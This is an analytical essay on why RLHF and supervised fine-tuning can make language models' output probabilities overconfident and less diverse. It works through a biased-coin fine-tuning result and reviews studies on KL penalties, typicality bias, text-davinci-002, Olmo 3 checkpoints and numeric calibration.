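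Both papers attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which is slightly misleading. Removing the penalty would make things worse, because the model would then always give the highest-reward answer. What they show is that the penalty does two jobs with a single weight. It can be split as

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × entropy of π − β × cross-entropy of π relative to π_ref.

The entropy term rewards the model for spreading out its answers, and the cross-entropy term penalises answers that are improbable under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give each term its own weight. If the entropy weight is w, the optimum becomes

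log odds after training = (β × log odds in the reference model + log odds of the preference)/w.

With β = 0.1 and w = 1, the model's probability for the coin ends up at 0.82, close to the raters' 0.8, but with the usual setting of w = β = 0.1, it ends up above 0.999999.

Xiao, Li and colleagues go further and remove the reference model, leaving the reward plus an entropy term with a weight of 1. The optimal model then matches the raters' preferences exactly. In practice, OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each token it writes, which generally indicates good text. It rose here because the entropy term rewards the model for spreading probability over an enormous number of meaningless responses. A modified version, which keeps the reference model's influence on improbable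 text, avoided the problem. It brought the models' probabilities closer to the reward model's preferences, reducing the KL divergence between them from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

### When raters prefer familiar text

So far the raters have had a reason to prefer "heads", but many requests have no best answer, such as those for a joke, a US state or a single coin flip. If raters had no preference between the two sides of the coin, the reward gap would be zero and the probability would stay at 0.8.

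*Verbalized Sampling*, named after a prompting method it proposes, argues that raters do have a preference in such cases. Its hypothesis is typicality bias, a tendency to prefer conventional text even when it is no more correct. The paper draws on findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. It uses a base model's log probability as a stand-in for typicality, and writes the reward as

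r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels out. Here r_true is the answer's actual merit, and α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the RLHF optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When two answers have equal merit, RLHF changes their relative odds only through the power γ. For the coin, the bias adds (α/β) × 1.39 to log odds that were already 1.39, so RLHF multiplies the log odds by 1 + α/β, which is γ. This has the same form as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. A γ of 2.5 is equivalent to a temperature of 0.4, which raises a probability of 0.8 to 0.97.

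To test whether raters have such a bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. For each response, they calculated the average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted a Bradley–Terry regression to predict which response in a pair had the higher helpfulness rating.

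The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. The estimates were only slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, when the analysis used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness statistically.

This is good evidence that raters favour text to which base models give high probability, but weaker evidence that they favour it because it is typical. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and base models may give higher probability to the clearer one.

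A second test covered four preference datasets and five smaller base models. The base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The test didn't match responses on correctness. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgments, so human psychology can't directly explain the result there.

The regression's α = 0.57 has to be converted before it goes into the formula for γ, because the regression used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. Suppose two responses each have 100 tokens, and one averages 0.1 nats more per token. The regression predicts a reward gap of 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.057. The total log probabilities differ by 10 nats, so the α for the formula is 0.057/10 = 0.0057. At β = 0.1, this gives γ = 1.06, which raises the coin's probability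 from 0.80 to only 0.81. Without the conversion, γ would be 6.7 and the probability would rise to 0.9999.

For a one-token answer the average and the total are the same, but there's little reason to assume that a bias estimated from long responses applies unchanged to the letter H. β also varies between training runs, and its effect depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Developers may also stop training before the model reaches the optimum. The HelpSteer estimates support a γ above 1, but they don't give its value for GPT-3.5 or any other particular model.

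### Is the target itself collapsed?

Another common explanation for collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as minimising the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ model), and reinforcement learning as minimising the reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ target). The forward divergence is large when the model gives little probability to something likely under the target, so a model that can't fit the target tends to spread its probability out. The reverse divergence is large when the model gives probability to something unlikely under the target, so the same model would tend to settle on one peak. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to this "mode-seeking" tendency.

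This doesn't explain why a model's probabilities for a coin flip sharpen. A model that can give "heads" any probability between 0 and 1 can match the target exactly, which minimizes both divergences. If the resulting probability is too extreme, either the target is too extreme or training failed to reach it.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this argument in general. The target is the optimum derived above, and its odds for any two answers are

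π*(y_1)/π*(y_2) = [π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2)] × exp((r(y_1) − r(y_2))/β).

When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small, a slight difference in reward concentrates nearly all the probability on one answer. When two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay as they were in the reference model, whatever β is, so if that model strongly favours one of several equally rewarded correct answers, the trained model will too. In both cases the distribution that training aims for lacks diversity, and a better optimisation algorithm would only bring the model closer to it.

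For the coin, however, RLHF should keep the reference model's odds, and it does if "heads" and "tails" earn equal rewards, so a probability of 0.8 stays at 0.8. Equal rewards explain why RLHF may fail to add diversity, but they can't explain why a calibrated probability would become more extreme.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy with the same limitation. They raise the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely produces, so that all good answers have equal probability under the target. For the coin, "tails" would get an extra reward of β ln 4, which would lower the probability of heads to 0.5. In the typicality formula, this corresponds to α = −β and γ = 0. Equal probabilities make sense for a chemist who wants a variety of promising molecules, but they would be wrong for simulating a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8.

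Nor does it help much to put a forward KL penalty in place of the usual one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, with this penalty, the probability of all the lower-reward answers together is at most

β × (their probability in the reference model)/(smallest reward gap).

With β = 0.01 and a reward gap of 0.1, this limits the probability of "tails" to at most 0.01 × 0.2/0.1 = 0.02. The exact solution gives "heads" a probability of 0.98, which is still far above 0.8 but less extreme than the 0.99999 under the usual penalty. It is less extreme because the probability of "tails" now shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially in 1/β.

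In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse a model that picks one of several outcomes using softmax and is trained by gradient ascent on its average reward. Each outcome's score changes at a rate equal to its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. If two answers earn the same above-average reward, the score of the more probable one therefore rises faster.

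With rewards for correct guesses, the log odds of heads grow at a rate of 1.2 × q(1 − q). The rate is 0.19 when q is 0.8 and 0.03 when q is 0.97, so growth slows but never reverses.

Their analysis also covers answers with equal rewards. Suppose "heads" and "tails" both earn 1 and any unusable answer earns 0, and the model starts with a probability of 0.72 for "heads", 0.18 for "tails" and 0.10 for an unusable answer. "Heads" and "tails" have the same advantage, but the score for "heads" initially rises four times as fast because the model produces it four times as often. The share of "heads" among the usable answers therefore rises from its initial 80%.

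| Unusable answers | Share of heads among usable answers |
|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 |

The model becomes sharper even though every mixture of "heads" and "tails" earns the same reward. This sharpening comes from how gradient ascent changes softmax scores. Sinha and colleagues describe the sharpening as independent of the optimisation algorithm, which seems too strong for this case.

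With a KL penalty, the log odds stop growing once they have risen by the reward gap divided by the penalty coefficient β, so when the rewards are equal, the optimum is the starting probability of 0.8. The rich-get-richer dynamics matter most when the penalty is weak or absent, or when training stops before the model reaches the optimum.

Sinha and colleagues corrected the dynamics by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With average rewards of 0.8 for "heads" and 0.2 for "tails", the model would settle at saying "heads" 80% of the time, the coin's true rate. They tested the method on a two-dimensional grid with four symmetric high-reward regions. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four and reduced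 the error from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the error fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

### Is the data or the objective to blame?

*Verbalized Sampling* describes typicality bias as a fundamental cause of collapse that could operate even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. GX-Chen and colleagues say that the objective causes collapse by construction. The two explanations are compatible, because the formula γ = 1 + α/β includes both. If the data has no bias, α is zero and RLHF doesn't sharpen the probabilities of equally good answers. The bias also has little effect when β is very large, because γ is then close to 1.

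The disagreement is about where the differences in reward come from. When β is small, almost any difference will concentrate the probabilities, even one caused by random error in the reward model. Typicality bias always pushes towards the answer that was most likely under the reference model, whereas random errors can favour any answer. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in favour of "heads" raises its probability from 0.8 to 0.97, while the same error in favour of "tails" lowers it to 0.35. Finding that RLHF models mostly collapse onto the answers that were already most likely under their base models would support typicality bias over random error. If they often collapse onto other answers, typicality bias can't be the main cause.

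Neither side's evidence settles the matter. The HelpSteer regressions show that preference data is biased, but the claim that a biased reward makes the model collapse relies on the formula. GX-Chen and colleagues report that changing the rewards made the outputs of language models and chemical models more diverse without reducing their quality. This shows that changing the objective can prevent collapse, but not that the original objective would have caused the same collapse with unbiased data, because a large enough correction to the rewards can offset a bias from any source.

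The theory also doesn't imply that every trained model will be too sharp. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, but reports that some models' outputs are too varied on some datasets.

For the coin, I think the reward matters more than the choice of KL penalty. The form of the penalty affects how far the probability moves, but if the rewards are equal, the probability stays at 0.8 under either form.

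### When sharpening is the intended behaviour

A developer may not want an assistant to give different users different answers just because it is uncertain. Suppose many users ask whether a claim is true, and the model's evidence supports a probability of 80%. If the model sampled its answer from that probability, it would say "yes" to about 80% of users and "no" to the rest. Answering "probably" every time would be more helpful.

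RLHF can sharpen a model's probabilities by rewarding a hedged answer more than a flat one. Suppose 80% of the claims a model is asked about are true. A flat "yes" or "no" earns 1 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, while "probably" earns 0.7 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The average rewards are 0.40 for "yes", −1.40 for "no" and 0.56 for "probably". Maximising the average reward therefore gives "probably" a token probability near 1. This isn't overconfidence, because the model now expresses its uncertainty through the word "probably" instead of by varying its answers.

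Sharpening can also remove noise. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. Amplifying the majority preference reduces the effect of such errors, as taking a vote does. In their experiments, the best results came from an entropy weight between the standard setting and the one that would reproduce the raters' preferences exactly.

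The defence holds only if the model can express its uncertainty. Suppose the evidence gives "yes" an 80% chance of being correct, but the prompt allows only "yes" or "no". The best policy is to answer "yes" every time, so neither the answer nor its token probability will reflect the 80%. Even when the model can write "probably" or "80%", the reward has to favour the accurate expression. If raters prefer confident-sounding answers, RLHF could make the model overstate its confidence in words as well as in token probabilities.

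Sharpening is hardest to justify when the user wants variation, as with story ideas or simulated coin flips. A rater who sees one "heads" can't reward the model for answering "tails" in 20% of other runs. A model trained mostly on questions with a best answer might also learn to pick the most likely option and do the same for coin flips, where nobody intended it.

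## Is RLHF the only stage of training that collapses probabilities?

Treutlein and colleagues treated it as established that RLHF causes mode collapse. The algebra shows how it could, but the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before RLHF might do the same. Part of RLHF's reputation for causing mode collapse also comes from a model that OpenAI hadn't trained with RLHF.

### The model behind the reputation

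Much of the early discussion of mode collapse in language models concerned text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that could follow instructions. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) compared it with davinci, an older OpenAI base model.

One test prompted models for a random integer between 0 and 100. An even choice would give each number a probability of about 1%. The probabilities from davinci were fairly close to that, with 42 slightly more likely. The top choice of text-davinci-002 was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70% depending on the wording of the prompt.

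Another prompt asked whether bugs are real. text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to this question, and the probabilities of its tokens were often above 99%. Small differences in token probability compound over a whole reply. If every token has a probability of 99%, a 40-token reply will appear word for word in 67% of runs. At 90% per token, it will appear in 1.5%.

Janus doubted that training had simply lowered the model's temperature. Raising the temperature setting to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before any sensible alternatives appeared. The ranking of the numbers also seemed unrelated to davinci's, apart from the high probability both models gave 42, whereas changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking. The collapse also depended on the prompt: when text-davinci-002 simulated a Python interpreter, its random numbers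 were more evenly distributed than davinci's.

Janus originally attributed the behaviour to RLHF in the post's title. Janus had discussed it in those terms with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. Then several sources told Janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model. OpenAI later described the method, FeedME, as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

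RLHF could still have indirectly caused the collapse in text-davinci-002. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that the highly rated outputs it was trained on came from a mix of earlier trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If RLHF had collapsed the probabilities of some of those earlier models, text-davinci-002 could have learned the collapse from their outputs. OpenAI didn't say how it had trained them.

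Selecting examples by rating can also sharpen probabilities by itself. Suppose a model gives a cautious answer half the time and a direct answer half the time, and labellers give top marks to 60% of the cautious answers but only 20% of the direct ones. The selected examples will then be 75% cautious, so the ratings have changed the target distribution even though the loss is still cross-entropy. If the model learns this distribution perfectly, its log odds of giving a cautious answer rise by ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, much as they would after a mild round of RLHF.

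### Three OpenAI models compared

In early 2023, a researcher at Conjecture, where Janus had done the original work, ran some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The strong preference for 97 didn't appear. On a second random-number prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models. Over a handful of prompts, the base model's outputs were not consistently the most varied, and the researcher concluded that RLHF was not especially likely to cause collapse. If anything, the supervised model seemed more prone to it.

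The follow-up also tried a story prompt about a lawyer working for Google's chatbot LaMDA. Janus had found that text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave early in the story, and the base model davinci did the same in six of ten attempts. But the researcher sampled these attempts at a temperature of 0.3, which multiplies log odds by 3.3 and would make any model look repetitive.

The follow-up also gave a theoretical reason. The KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the model's entropy can move from that of the reference model, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such limit. This argument is true but weak, since a penalty of typical weight still allows near-certain predictions. The researcher conceded that the bound on entropy might be too loose to matter in practice.

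A commenter pointed out that davinci was the wrong base model, because OpenAI had built both later models on code-davinci-002. The researcher added that model, and the conclusions barely changed. The correction also affects Janus's comparison, because a difference in ranking between text-davinci-002 and davinci might have come from their different base models.

A more serious objection was that the entropy of single tokens could miss some kinds of repetition. The commenter who raised it had found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry. Another RLHF model was known for stories that always ended at a wedding party. Such a model could word each sentence in many ways, and so have normal entropy at each step, even though every story reached the same ending. The researcher agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure, and had tried comparing whole replies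 by their embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), but the results looked unreliable.

The follow-up also argued that, since text-davinci-003 showed little collapse, copying from RLHF models was unlikely to explain the collapse in text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-003 came out later, so it can't have generated the examples that text-davinci-002 was trained on. The comparison shows little more than that a model can go through RLHF without collapsing on these prompts, because there were so few of them and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the training process.

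### Calibration before and after post-training

The objection about measurement doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, where a single token gives the whole answer. In March 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy almost exactly, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), the error rose to 0.074.

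These plots became standard evidence that RLHF damages calibration, and the Conjecture researcher added a note acknowledging them. But the plots only compare the model before and after post-training, so they can't show how much of the damage came from supervised fine-tuning.

Kadavath and colleagues had already found something similar in 2022. Their models looked very poorly calibrated after RLHF, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. If dividing the log odds by 2.5 restores calibration, RLHF must have multiplied them by about 2.5 while preserving most of the information they carried. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair.

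The same factor fits the 0.8 coin but not the 0.7 coin, so it only partly supports the RLHF explanation of the Coins result. The Coins models also went through another round of supervised fine-tuning after RLHF, which may have contributed to the result.

Adjusting the temperature has worked less well elsewhere. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same optimum as RLHF but trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Adjusting the temperature reduced the model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113, while further fine-tuning designed for calibration reduced it to 0.024. A single temperature applies the same correction to every question, so it can't fully correct a model that is much more overconfident on some questions than on others.

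The difference between multiple-choice questions and open-ended text helps reconcile Kadavath and colleagues' success with Janus's failure. On a question with a few lettered options, a higher temperature moves probability from the most likely option to the others. In open-ended text, it also moves probability to tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense. A hypothetical distribution might have one dominant token, nine sensible alternatives and 50,000 nonsensical ones.

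| | Total probability at T = 1 | Total probability at T = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant token | 99% | 18% |
| Nine sensible alternatives | 0.9% | 4% |
| 50,000 nonsensical tokens | 0.1% | 78% |

The sensible alternatives gain some probability, but the nonsense gains far more. Janus's temperature test therefore can't show whether training changed the relative probabilities of the sensible answers the way a lower temperature would.

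### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used 13 of these checkpoints, all from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, to find where the models' outputs became less varied.

The Think models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the RL-Zero models, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

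For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, removed any written reasoning, turned each answer into an embedding and measured diversity as the average distance between pairs. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks such as summarising, coding and story writing.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
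|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both full lines, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest drop. By another of the study's measures, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for 16 answers from the finished models.

The two lines are not independent, however. The developers started the Instruct line from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, which had already reduced diversity by 62%. The Instruct line's own supervised fine-tuning then brought back 24 points, which gives the net change of −38.

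Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the difference. The Think examples came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. A student that learns from two similar teachers has a narrow distribution to copy, and cross-entropy rewards it for copying accurately. As with text-davinci-002, this doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through reinforcement learning, so some of the narrowing in the supervised stage may have come from the teachers' own training.

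The figures for DPO also depend on the stages before it, since a stage can look harmless when an earlier one has left it little to remove. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points of diversity that the Instruct model still had (37%), but 4 of the remaining 38 points in the Think line (11%).

The 93% for RL-Zero does not show that RLHF preserves diversity. The RL-Zero models were rewarded mostly for passing automatic checks, such as whether a sum was correct or a program ran, and many differently worded answers can pass the same check. Their training used no model of human preferences, which could have favoured one wording over another, and no KL penalty. It also changed the models less overall. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. The same kind of reinforcement learning could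 have a large effect where it did concentrate the answers. In the Instruct line, one stage of it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

### Less varied text can be better calibrated

All these figures measure how much the answers to a prompt differ, and a drop in diversity isn't necessarily a loss of calibration. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a model that answers "heads" in half its runs produces more varied output than one that answers "heads" in 80%, but only the second is calibrated. Similarly, on factual and arithmetic questions, a model that goes from solving 56% of problems to solving 93% will give less varied answers because it makes fewer mistakes.

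To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers, on six tasks where answers can be checked. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, compared with 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks. On one of the coding tasks, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the variety lost on that task had consisted of errors.

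The study also supports the commenter who distrusted the entropy of single tokens. In creative writing, the finished Think model used more varied words than the base model but told more similar stories. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

One result comes close to measuring calibration. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, for every model. The models often repeated the same misconception across samples, so an answer's frequency would have been a poor guide to whether it was true.

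### Prompts that state the odds

Calibration is much easier to check when the prompt gives numerical odds. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which, for example, someone draws a marble from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue ones, and measured the model's token probabilities for each colour. They made 165,000 of these problems by varying the numbers, the colours and the order of the options. Another 33,600 word problems described other situations, such as lightning striking one tree in a grove of spruce and cedar. In the last 4,500 problems, the model had to pick a number uniformly from a short range.

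The researchers tested the base and chat versions of eight open models, along with four of OpenAI's chat models. The table shows averages over the eight open models. The distance is the straight-line distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better.

| | Colours | Word problems | Number ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on valid options, base | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
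| Probability on valid options, chat | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Change in entropy from base to chat | −0.50 bits | −0.36 bits | −1.19 bits |
| Distance from correct odds, base | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Distance from correct odds, chat | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The entropy fell on all three sets. For the colours, the correct probabilities had an average entropy of 0.81 bits, the same as a 75:25 choice. The base models were close to this level, but the chat models averaged about 0.38 bits, the same as a 93:7 choice.

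The chat models were slightly closer than the base models to the correct odds on colours and no further from them on word problems. But the colour comparison is unfair to the base models, because their distances also reflect the probability they put on words that weren't valid colours, which was most of it. If a base model gave the valid colours a total of 0.38 and divided it perfectly between them in a 34:66 problem, its distance from the correct odds would still be 0.46. The number ranges allow a fairer comparison, because both versions put over 90% of their probability on valid answers. There the chat models were more than three times as far from the correct odds as the base models.

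The base models gave the most likely number an average probability of 28%, and the chat models gave it 66%, when the correct figure was 23%. The chat models did worse even though the researchers told only them to produce calibrated probabilities. One chat model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, hardly collapsed. It gave its top number 33%, so turning a base model into a chat model doesn't have to cause collapse.

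If chat training sharpened the probabilities only by lowering the temperature, or only because raters favoured typical text, the base model's top answer should have stayed on top. In the number problems it did so 48% of the time, compared with about 23% expected from random choices among the valid numbers. The chat models therefore tended to exaggerate an existing preference, but in about half of the problems they settled on a different number. The different prompts may account for some of these switches.

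Individual cases vary even more. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, making the log odds more than 500 times the correct value. With 51 purple and 98 white, it gave white 75.5%, making the log odds only 1.7 times the correct value. On the same problem, GPT-4o-mini gave 99.8% to purple, the less likely colour. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever option came first in the prompt. In Coins, by contrast, the average error always favoured the likelier side.

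Lovering and colleagues attribute the collapse to instruction tuning, which is reasonable if the term covers all training between the base and chat versions. Their comparison, like OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, includes no intermediate checkpoint, so it can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of training on preferences.

### Does supervised fine-tuning damage calibration?

Supervised fine-tuning will produce near-certainty if the training data contain only one kind of answer. In controlled experiments for *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas where each option expressed one of two opposed values, such as individualism and collectivism. Every training label favoured the same side. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama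 3.1.

All three methods made the models increasingly favor the side they had trained on. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even on work and family, topics the researchers had kept out of training. The models also became worse at taking the opposite side when prompted to.

The study doesn't rank the methods. Dierking and colleagues say their measures of training pressure have no common scale across methods, and they recorded only which option was more likely, so a probability of 0.51 counted the same as 0.99. More importantly, the supervised models were doing what the loss rewarded. When every label is for the same side, the cross-entropy loss on the training questions is lowest when the model gives that side a probability of 1, so a model whose probabilities collapse this way still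 matches the data.

A model trained with cross-entropy should reproduce the mixture of answers in its data. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to answers longer than one token. They sampled several answers to each question and used another language model to group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. If a model was calibrated, its most common answer would be right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence was 70%.

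Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its top answer whenever its confidence is 70%. With two possible answers, this would lower the loss by 0.023 nats per question. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes such adjustments when they are easy to learn, which is plausible but only partly proved.

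The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can tell how it is likely to answer before it starts writing. The researchers therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly, but not necessarily when they reasoned first. They tested this on four sets of questions, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. As predicted, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning, so some miscalibration appears without any post-training.

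Chat models were not reliably calibrated in any format. One comparison separated the training stages by testing a Mistral base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss, while DPO replaces it with a loss that doesn't reward calibrated answers.

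In Olmo 3, the biggest drop in diversity came during supervised fine-tuning, while in this Mistral model the damage to calibration came during preference training. These findings are compatible because a model can learn a narrow set of answers and still give each one the right probability. The Mistral result is more relevant to Coins, although it covers only one family of models and concerns confidence in facts.

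It also makes the Coins result harder to explain. The last stage of training there was supervised fine-tuning on mixed answers, and each answer was so short that the model didn't need to plan ahead. Correcting the 0.8 coin would have lowered the loss by about ten times as much as correcting the overconfident model in the example, yet training didn't make that correction.

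## Which explanation fits the coin result?

*Connecting the Dots* suggests that the inflated biases may come from mode collapse left over from RLHF or from an undisclosed step in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation experimentally. Unless a study is named, the arguments below are calculations from the paper's reported averages and from simplified models of training. They can show that an explanation is hard to reconcile with the reported results, but they can't identify the cause.

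### Collapse left over from RLHF

If RLHF had left GPT-3.5 with a strong bias towards answering "H", fine-tuning on coin flips would start from bad probabilities. The cross-entropy optimum would still be correct, because it depends only on the flips. For a single prompt, gradient descent changes the log odds of heads at a rate proportional to p − q, where p is the coin's true rate of heads and q is the model's probability of heads. Training therefore moves q towards p from any starting point.

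An old collapse could survive if training stopped too early, or if the service penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. Either would leave q between its initial value and the true rate, which can't explain the results for the 0.8 coins. As noted earlier, the likelier side of at least one biased coin presumably started at 0.5 or below, so it should have ended at 0.8 or below. Even if the other coin's likelier side ended at 1, the average would be at most 0.9, and every model trained on 0.8 coins averaged more than that.

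Suppose the model starts by giving heads a probability of 0.99 for every coin, and training moves the log odds halfway to the correct value. The model then gives heads 0.95 for the heads-biased coin, which looks like the reported error. But it gives tails only 0.17 for the tails-biased coin, so the average probability it gives to the favored side is 0.56.

The same limit for the 0.7 coins is 0.85, and their average learned bias was 0.82. So unfinished training could explain the 0.7 result if the two coins had ended up with very different learned biases, but it can't explain both results.

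Another version of the guess is that RLHF changed the network so that its later layers exaggerate any preference they receive. Suppose those layers multiply log odds by 2.5. Fine-tuning computes its loss from the output, after the multiplication, so it would compensate by training the earlier layers to produce log odds of 0.55. The later layers would turn that into 1.39, which is a probability of 0.8. The exaggeration would make the model learn the bias faster, but learning would still stop at the same output probability.

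RLHF could explain the coin result only if it affected how the network learns in a way that prevents the correction. That is possible in a large network, but it is much more specific than the claim that RLHF causes mode collapse.

### A fixed sharpening factor

Training would not correct sharpening that happens after the loss is calculated. The simplest kind of sharpening is a lower temperature, which multiplies all log odds by the same factor, but matching the coin result would take a factor of 2.5 for the 0.8 coins and only 1.8 for the 0.7 coins.

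Rounding doesn't explain the difference between the factors. For the 0.7 coins, the unrounded average could be anywhere from 0.815 to 0.825, which gives a factor between 1.75 and 1.83. For the 0.8 coins, it could be anywhere from 0.965 to 0.975, which gives a factor between 2.4 and 2.6.

Averaging over models and prompts has too small an effect to hide a common factor. The effect arises because an average of probabilities differs from the probability at the average log odds. If the log odds are normally distributed with the same spread for each coin, averaging lowers the prediction for the 0.7 coin only from 0.89 to about 0.88. The prediction would fall to 0.82 only if the log odds varied much more for the 0.7 coin than for the 0.8 coin.

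A simpler pattern does fit both numbers. The distance from 0.5 grows by a factor of about 1.6 for each coin, from 0.2 to 0.32 for one and from 0.3 to 0.47 for the other. This may well be a coincidence, because there are only two independent points. It also can't be a general rule, because it would give any coin with a rate above about 0.82 a probability greater than 1.

The factor of 2.5 probably has no connection to the temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used to correct their RLHF model's calibration. They studied another company's model, on questions it could already answer to some extent, and they measured it straight after RLHF. The coin models had gone through another round of cross-entropy training, which should have removed such a factor. Before that round, the models had no information about the coins, so their log odds were zero, and multiplying zero by 2.5 still gives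 zero.

### Noise and repetition

Each training step in Coins used only four rows, so chance affected every update. In the simplest model of this process, the network has one adjustable number z for each coin, the log odds of its likelier side. After each flip,

new z = old z + η(y − q),

where y is 1 if the likelier side came up and 0 if it didn't, and η is the learning rate. Adding up N updates and rearranging gives

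average q = average y − (final z − initial z)/(ηN).

Once z settles into a stable range, the last term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The average prediction must then equal the true rate, however noisy the updates are.

Over four passes through the data, a model saw each biased coin 6,000 times, and a 0.8 coin showed its likelier side exactly 4,800 times. If η is 0.1 and z climbs from 0 to 3.48 (a probability of 0.97), the average prediction during training is 0.794. A model like this could finish at 0.97 after a streak of the likelier side, but it couldn't have stayed there for long. A random order of flips would typically leave the final probability within about 0.04 of 0.8, below it as often as above.

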